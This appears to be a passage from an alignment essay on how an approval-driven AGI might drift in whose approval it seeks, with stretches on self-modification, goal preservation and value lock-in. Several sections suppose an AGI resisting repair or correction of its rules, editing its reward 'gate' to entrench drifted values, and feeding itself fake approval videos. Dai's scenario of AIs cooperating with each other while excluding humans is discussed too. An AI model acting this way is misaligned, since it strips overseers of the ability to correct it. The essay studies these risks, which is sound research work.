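| Someone born in 2100 | Counts from birth | Doesn't count | Could be appointed later | Not in the starting group |
| An upload of Hugh | Depends on its face and voice | Counts if it looks like him | Depends on the rules | Undecided |

The AGI could mistake a stranger for Hugh even if nobody tries to impersonate him. Suppose its classifier makes this mistake with one stranger in 10,000, and the AGI makes a million video calls a day, ten of them with the real Hugh. Each day, it will mistake a stranger for Hugh in about 100 calls, ten times the number it has with Hugh himself. The company could use passwords or a secure line to identify him, but then whoever controlled those would control the approval.

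People usually stop enjoying a compliment when they learn it came from a swindler, but an AGI might keep enjoying a fake Hugh's approval if the classifier still rewarded it whenever Hugh's face appeared. It would learn to value the fake Hugh's approval as much as the real Hugh's, much as a gosling can learn to follow a box as if it were its mother.

After Hugh dies, the AGI could keep imagining what he would think. Byrnes notes in *Act-based* that what matters is what the admirer believes his idol values, even if the belief is wrong. The imagined Hugh could keep the AGI honest for a while, but he would go out of date, like any imagined judge that nobody corrects.

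Caring about someone's welfare without relying on their approval makes sense for infants as well as for copies. Baum points out that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15, which is a lot of people to exclude, although their parents can often speak for them. A baby will smile at someone who pulls faces, but its smile doesn't show whether the AGI is running the hospital well. An AGI could care how the baby feels through something like Sympathy Reward, and rely on the parents and nurses for approval.

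The same arrangement might not protect animals. Byrnes thinks most people want animals treated well when it costs them nothing, but treating farm animals well is expensive. Baum worries that if robots running factory farms learned their values only from humans, they would copy the managers' callousness. An AGI could sympathize with pigs without needing their approval, but its designers would have to extend its sympathy to animals deliberately, and Byrnes is inclined not to.

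People who don't exist yet can't react, so somebody would have to speak for them. Baum calls this measurement by proxy and compares it to asking a trusted friend to vote for you. Using a proxy is better than ignoring future people, since an AGI that wanted only living people's approval could please them by using up resources that later generations will need. But no one can check whether the proxy is right. The AGI may also influence what future people are like, including whether they will approve of it.

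An upload of Hugh would know what he knew and could keep learning after he died, which makes it more useful than a memory. But if the company ran a thousand copies, they would start with nearly the same opinions and come to disagree over the years. If one of them approved of something that the living Hugh hated, the AGI couldn't use a classifier that recognized only his face to decide which of them to believe.

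## Keeping the set fixed while the agent learns and changes itself

Suppose designers agree that every living adult should count, and they build an AGI that follows this rule. Even if the AGI never brainwashes anybody or makes copies of itself to admire it, it could end up wanting the approval of different beings, because the rule could change.

### How the rule could change

The AGI might learn something that changes what it means by "person". At first it assumes that every body has one mind. Then it reads about patients whose surgeons cut the connection between the halves of their brains, leaving each half able to act on information the other lacks. It also meets a woman who relies on an implant to remember things. Its old concept might split into several, such as a living body, a set of memories, and something that can hold an opinion. It could then seek the approval of any of these.

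The weights could also shift gradually. People tend to shut somebody out when that feels better than empathising, and Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* says they do this constantly without noticing. If an AGI felt slightly better whenever it ignored a rude user, then after a year it might hardly react to rude people at all, without ever having decided to change, much as a teenager turns from parents to friends.

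The AGI could also edit itself deliberately, as the commenter on Byrnes's essay did by imagining a different person's approval. It would face a similar choice if it helped build its successor, since somebody has to write the new system's reward function.

An AGI could refuse every deliberate edit and still change through learning, so preventing one kind of change wouldn't necessarily prevent the others.

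### Why an agent might refuse to edit its rule

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still wants to. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this argument holds. In one example, an AI plays chess through a text interface with a bug. If the AI types a certain command instead of a move, its goal changes to one that every possible outcome satisfies perfectly.

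Their agents give each moment a score *u* between 0 and 1, and value a future by adding up the scores, with later moments counting for less:

value = u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the agent cares about later moments. Suppose an AGI scores each day by how pleased its developers are, and γ is 0.9. If it keeps this rule, it will do careful work and score 0.6 every day. It could instead edit the rule so that only an imaginary fan counts, and this fan is always delighted (1.0). It would then neglect the developers, whose approval would fall to 0.1. Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10, three kinds of agent would value the two options like this (the numbers are invented):

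| Kind of agent | How it judges the edit | Keep the rule | Edit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the rule it will have afterwards | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present rule, without realising that the edit will change what it does | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present rule, knowing what it will do afterwards | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the edit, the ignorant agent is indifferent and might make it by accident, and the realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing perfectly will only change itself in ways that leave it acting just as well by its original standard. It could still rewrite its code to run faster, and its designers wouldn't need to punish self-modification.

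The proof assumes that the agent knows what every edit will do. A real AGI might tidy up its memory and not realise that it had deleted what made it care about quiet people. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this framework, so the result doesn't rule out a gradual shift in the weights. It also doesn't stop the chess player from tampering with the program that reports who won. An AGI might similarly leave its rule alone but show itself videos of Hugh looking delighted.

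Even where the result holds, designers might not like it. Suppose they discover that their AGI recognises people by their voices and has been ignoring deaf people who only sign. A realistic agent would resist being repaired, because its current rule gives those people's opinions no weight. Everitt and colleagues point out that, similarly, an agent whose goal is meant to change as it learns what people value would have a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

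### Is it irrational to let a goal go?

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler think Omohundro's argument proves less than it seems to. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational, even though doing so makes the agent less likely to achieve that goal. Someone who gives up a goal on Monday and does nothing about it on Tuesday isn't failing at anything she wants on Tuesday.

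A critic replied online with a simplified version of one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will wake up on the second no longer wanting to paint it. The critic thinks she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and has to keep wanting it to get one.

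The critic is right if Marian judges tomorrow by what she wants today. Southan replies, in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, that she could use today's goal to think about tomorrow and still regard the goal's failure as irrelevant, because by then it won't be hers. He accepts that an AI might keep its goals for other reasons. Another commenter expects people to build AIs that judge the future by their present goals, since humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for very useful AIs that don't. This is only an opinion, but it makes the dispute less important for designers, because an AGI's behavior depends on how it evaluates the future, whether or not philosophers would call it rational.

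Byrnes explains in a footnote to *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that a brain-like AGI would protect its present desires, not its reward function. But the gate and the weights are part of the reward function. If an AGI had already drifted from wanting its developers' respect to wanting that of one brilliant mathematician, it might edit the gate to make sure nobody ever took her place, which would lock in the drift.

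Updating such an AGI's list of approvers every month also wouldn't get it used to being corrected. Byrnes sees no way for past changes to make it accept the next one, because its plans always come from its current desires.

### Changes that your friends would admire

All this assumes that an agent wants to keep a desire because of what the desire will help it get. An AGI that wants to cure cancer should want to keep wanting to, because otherwise it will stop working before it finds a cure. But Byrnes thinks we humans mostly judge our own desires by asking, more or less, what our friends and idols would think of us if they could read our minds. They can't, but our own reward function can respond to our thoughts.

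Suppose a young man at law school dreams of getting rich. He comes to admire a lawyer who defends poor tenants, and he imagines her wincing at his dream. The dream starts to embarrass him, and he is proud when it fades. He doesn't try to protect his wish for money, even though losing it will make him poorer. Byrnes concludes that Approval Reward creates no particular force for keeping one's desires. If the people we admire think well of those who change, we will usually want to change too.

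He qualifies this in his seventh footnote. Other parts of the reward function can still give an agent reasons to keep its desires. The loop between what we endorse and whom we admire can also mildly lock in our desires. Approval Reward makes people want to impress someone in the future as well as feel proud now. If an AGI is looking forward to showing Hugh a proof next month, it has a reason to make sure it still cares what Hugh thinks then.

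An approval-driven AGI would probably have some reason to protect its approver set, but nobody knows how strong that reason would be. Its strength might also depend on Hugh's character. If Hugh is vain, the AGI will imagine him hurt by the idea of being replaced. If he is modest and keeps telling it to think for itself, it may imagine him pleased that it has outgrown him. It might then turn to Ines, whom Hugh respects, and later to Jo, whom Ines respects. After a few such changes, it could be trying to impress somebody Hugh would have despised, even though its idol at the time approved of each one.

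Byrnes is nevertheless fairly hopeful. The *Notes* suggest that programmers could pick whom an AGI admires, but he adds in a footnote that the AGI might eventually undo their decisions by modifying itself or building a successor. He thinks all his proposals would survive this, if they work at all, but admits that he hasn't thought about it very carefully. His imagined pessimist is horrified at relying on a "convoluted Rube Goldberg plan" when an AGI may be able to change itself in ways no human could.

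### Labels that stop working

Suppose a company pays people to watch short video clips and mark whether each one shows a person whose approval should count. These labels train the AGI's quick, intuitive judgments, and for the first year they work well. Then other companies start selling lifelike video avatars run by simple AI programs. The labellers see an avatar's worried face for four seconds and mark it as a person.

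If the AGI keeps learning from the labels, it will come to want the avatars' approval, which is easy to produce. The company wanted its labels to pick out people who could judge the AGI's behaviour, but they did this only as long as everything with a human face was a human.

The company could stop the labelling before any avatars appear, but the AGI would go on learning about everything else. After reading a lot of philosophy and neuroscience, it might come to think of a person as a pattern of information that could run on a brain or a computer. The labels were about faces, bodies and voices, so they don't determine which patterns count as people. The AGI might start reacting to some avatars as it does to people, or stop reacting that way to a human being who is asleep.

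The same problem arises in deciding whether to keep correcting an imagined Hugh, and Byrnes calls it the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". More careful labelling would help for a while, but new technology would keep producing cases that the company hadn't foreseen. Avoiding new technology wouldn't be enough either, because he believes that thinking hard about philosophy can change an AGI's concepts just as severely. He quotes Dai, who wrote in 2012 that losing faith in God isn't a very severe change, because the believer's old world contained gods, people and matter, and the new one still contains people and matter. A world made only of microscopic particles is much less familiar.

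Byrnes calls the choice of whether to fix an AGI's values at all the "value drift dilemma." The company could permanently lock in the rule that only biological humans count. It could then predict fairly well whom the AGI would care about in fifty years. But the AGI could never come to respect an upload of Hugh, even if the upload was just as wise as he was. The rule might also break down when people began replacing parts of their brains with electronics. If the company didn't lock anything in, the AGI could adapt to such cases, but nobody could say in advance whom it would end up caring about.

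Byrnes says that on both dilemmas he kept rejecting each plan because of one problem and its replacement because of the other. He eventually decided that the dilemmas are unavoidable, since they would apply to humanity's future even if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he would mostly keep supplying labels and leave the values open. His preferred AGI would begin by studying the world and giving advice, which would delay some of the most drastic changes until it had thought about them. He also trusts it to look ahead and protect whatever it cares about. But this would protect the designers' list of approvers only if the AGI cared about that list too.

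### When the circle widens

In 1869 the historian William Lecky wrote that human concern had spread from the family to the class, the nation and all humanity, and was beginning to reach animals. People still argue about how steady this progress has been. But almost everyone now thinks slaveholders were wrong to treat the people they enslaved as property, and wouldn't want their rule to have lasted forever.

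Suppose that in 1800 ten planters had built an AGI that counted only their own approval. They approved of it (+0.5) because it ran their plantations efficiently, while the ninety people they had enslaved hated it (−0.9). If the AGI averaged approval and began to count all one hundred people, its average would fall from 0.5 to −0.76. It might then help the ninety to escape and win their approval (+0.6), but the planters would come to hate it (−1), and its average would recover only to 0.44.

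A realistic agent would refuse to widen its gate, because by its present rule it would lose the planters' approval and gain nothing. It would refuse to count an imaginary fan for the same reason. An AGI that protects its rule therefore resists moral progress as well as corruption, so keeping an approver set fixed doesn't show that it was the right one.

An AGI that judged its desires by what its idols would admire might do better. If it admired a Quaker who was ashamed of slavery, it could become ashamed too, and proud of having changed. But an admired slaveholder could lead it to approve of slavery in the same way.

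One clue is whether the change makes life easier for the agent. Counting an imaginary fan would immediately bring the AGI more approval, whereas counting the enslaved people would confront it with ninety people who had good reason to be angry. Developers could be especially suspicious of any change that raised the AGI's reward. The test isn't reliable, though. A convert who starts to crave a harsh guru's approval makes her life harder without making any moral progress, and a man who stops caring what his cruel father thinks may be happier and also right to stop.

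The history of moral concern is also mostly about whose welfare matters, not whose judgment. An AGI could start caring about bees and babies without changing its approver set. But for enslaved people, concern for their welfare wouldn't have been enough. A kind master could feed them well and still ignore their opinion of slavery, which they understood best.

The set has shrunk in places as well. Some people used to worry about what their dead ancestors thought of them, but many of their descendants don't. Whether this is progress depends partly on whether the dead can still have opinions. An AGI that learned more about the world might also drop some of its approvers for good reasons, but its designers would have trouble telling those reasons from excuses.

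### Trusting an AGI like the next generation

Parents accept that their children will change whose opinions they care about. In his April 2025 exchange with Dai, Byrnes compared trusting an AGI to trusting the next generation. He even suggested defining "good" as whatever an AGI with suitable drives came to want after learning and reflection.

Dai worried that an AGI might make permanent mistakes, such as locking in its values. Earlier generations denied women the vote, and later ones could correct this because the earlier ones couldn't make their rule permanent, but a powerful AGI might be able to. Dai also didn't think it was enough to say that values have always drifted unpredictably. He hoped people would use the arrival of AI to get better at philosophy, so that they could handle such changes in a more principled way.

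Byrnes answered that people work out what is right by combining reasoning with their social and moral instincts. If that can lead somewhere good in humans, it can do the same in an AI that has both. If it can't, he thinks we are doomed anyway. An AI might even do better, since programmers could weaken drives such as the wish for status, although they might not know what they were doing until it was too late.

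Rethinking values can go well in an AI, but that doesn't make a good outcome likely. Children inherit roughly the same instincts as their parents and grow up among older people who can argue with them for decades. Programmers would have to write an AGI's instincts themselves, and it might rethink its values in an afternoon.

Dai gave an example in which the process goes badly for humans even though the AIs reason just as humans would. In it, humans and AIs both eventually conclude that they should be selfish but cooperate with anyone powerful. If humans had already handed over their power, the AIs would cooperate with each other and have no reason to include humans. This would happen without anyone tampering with the AIs' values.

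Byrnes found it hard to believe that any amount of reflection would make him stop wanting friendship and compassion in the world. An AI with similar drives might not stop either. But he accepted that this leaves open whether the AI would feel friendly toward other AIs, humans, animals or teddy bears. The answer would start from the AGI's crude detectors, which reflection would then smooth out, and he thought designers would have to consider very carefully how to set this up. If they got it wrong in a powerful enough AGI, Dai's objection would apply, because the people it left out might never be able to correct it.
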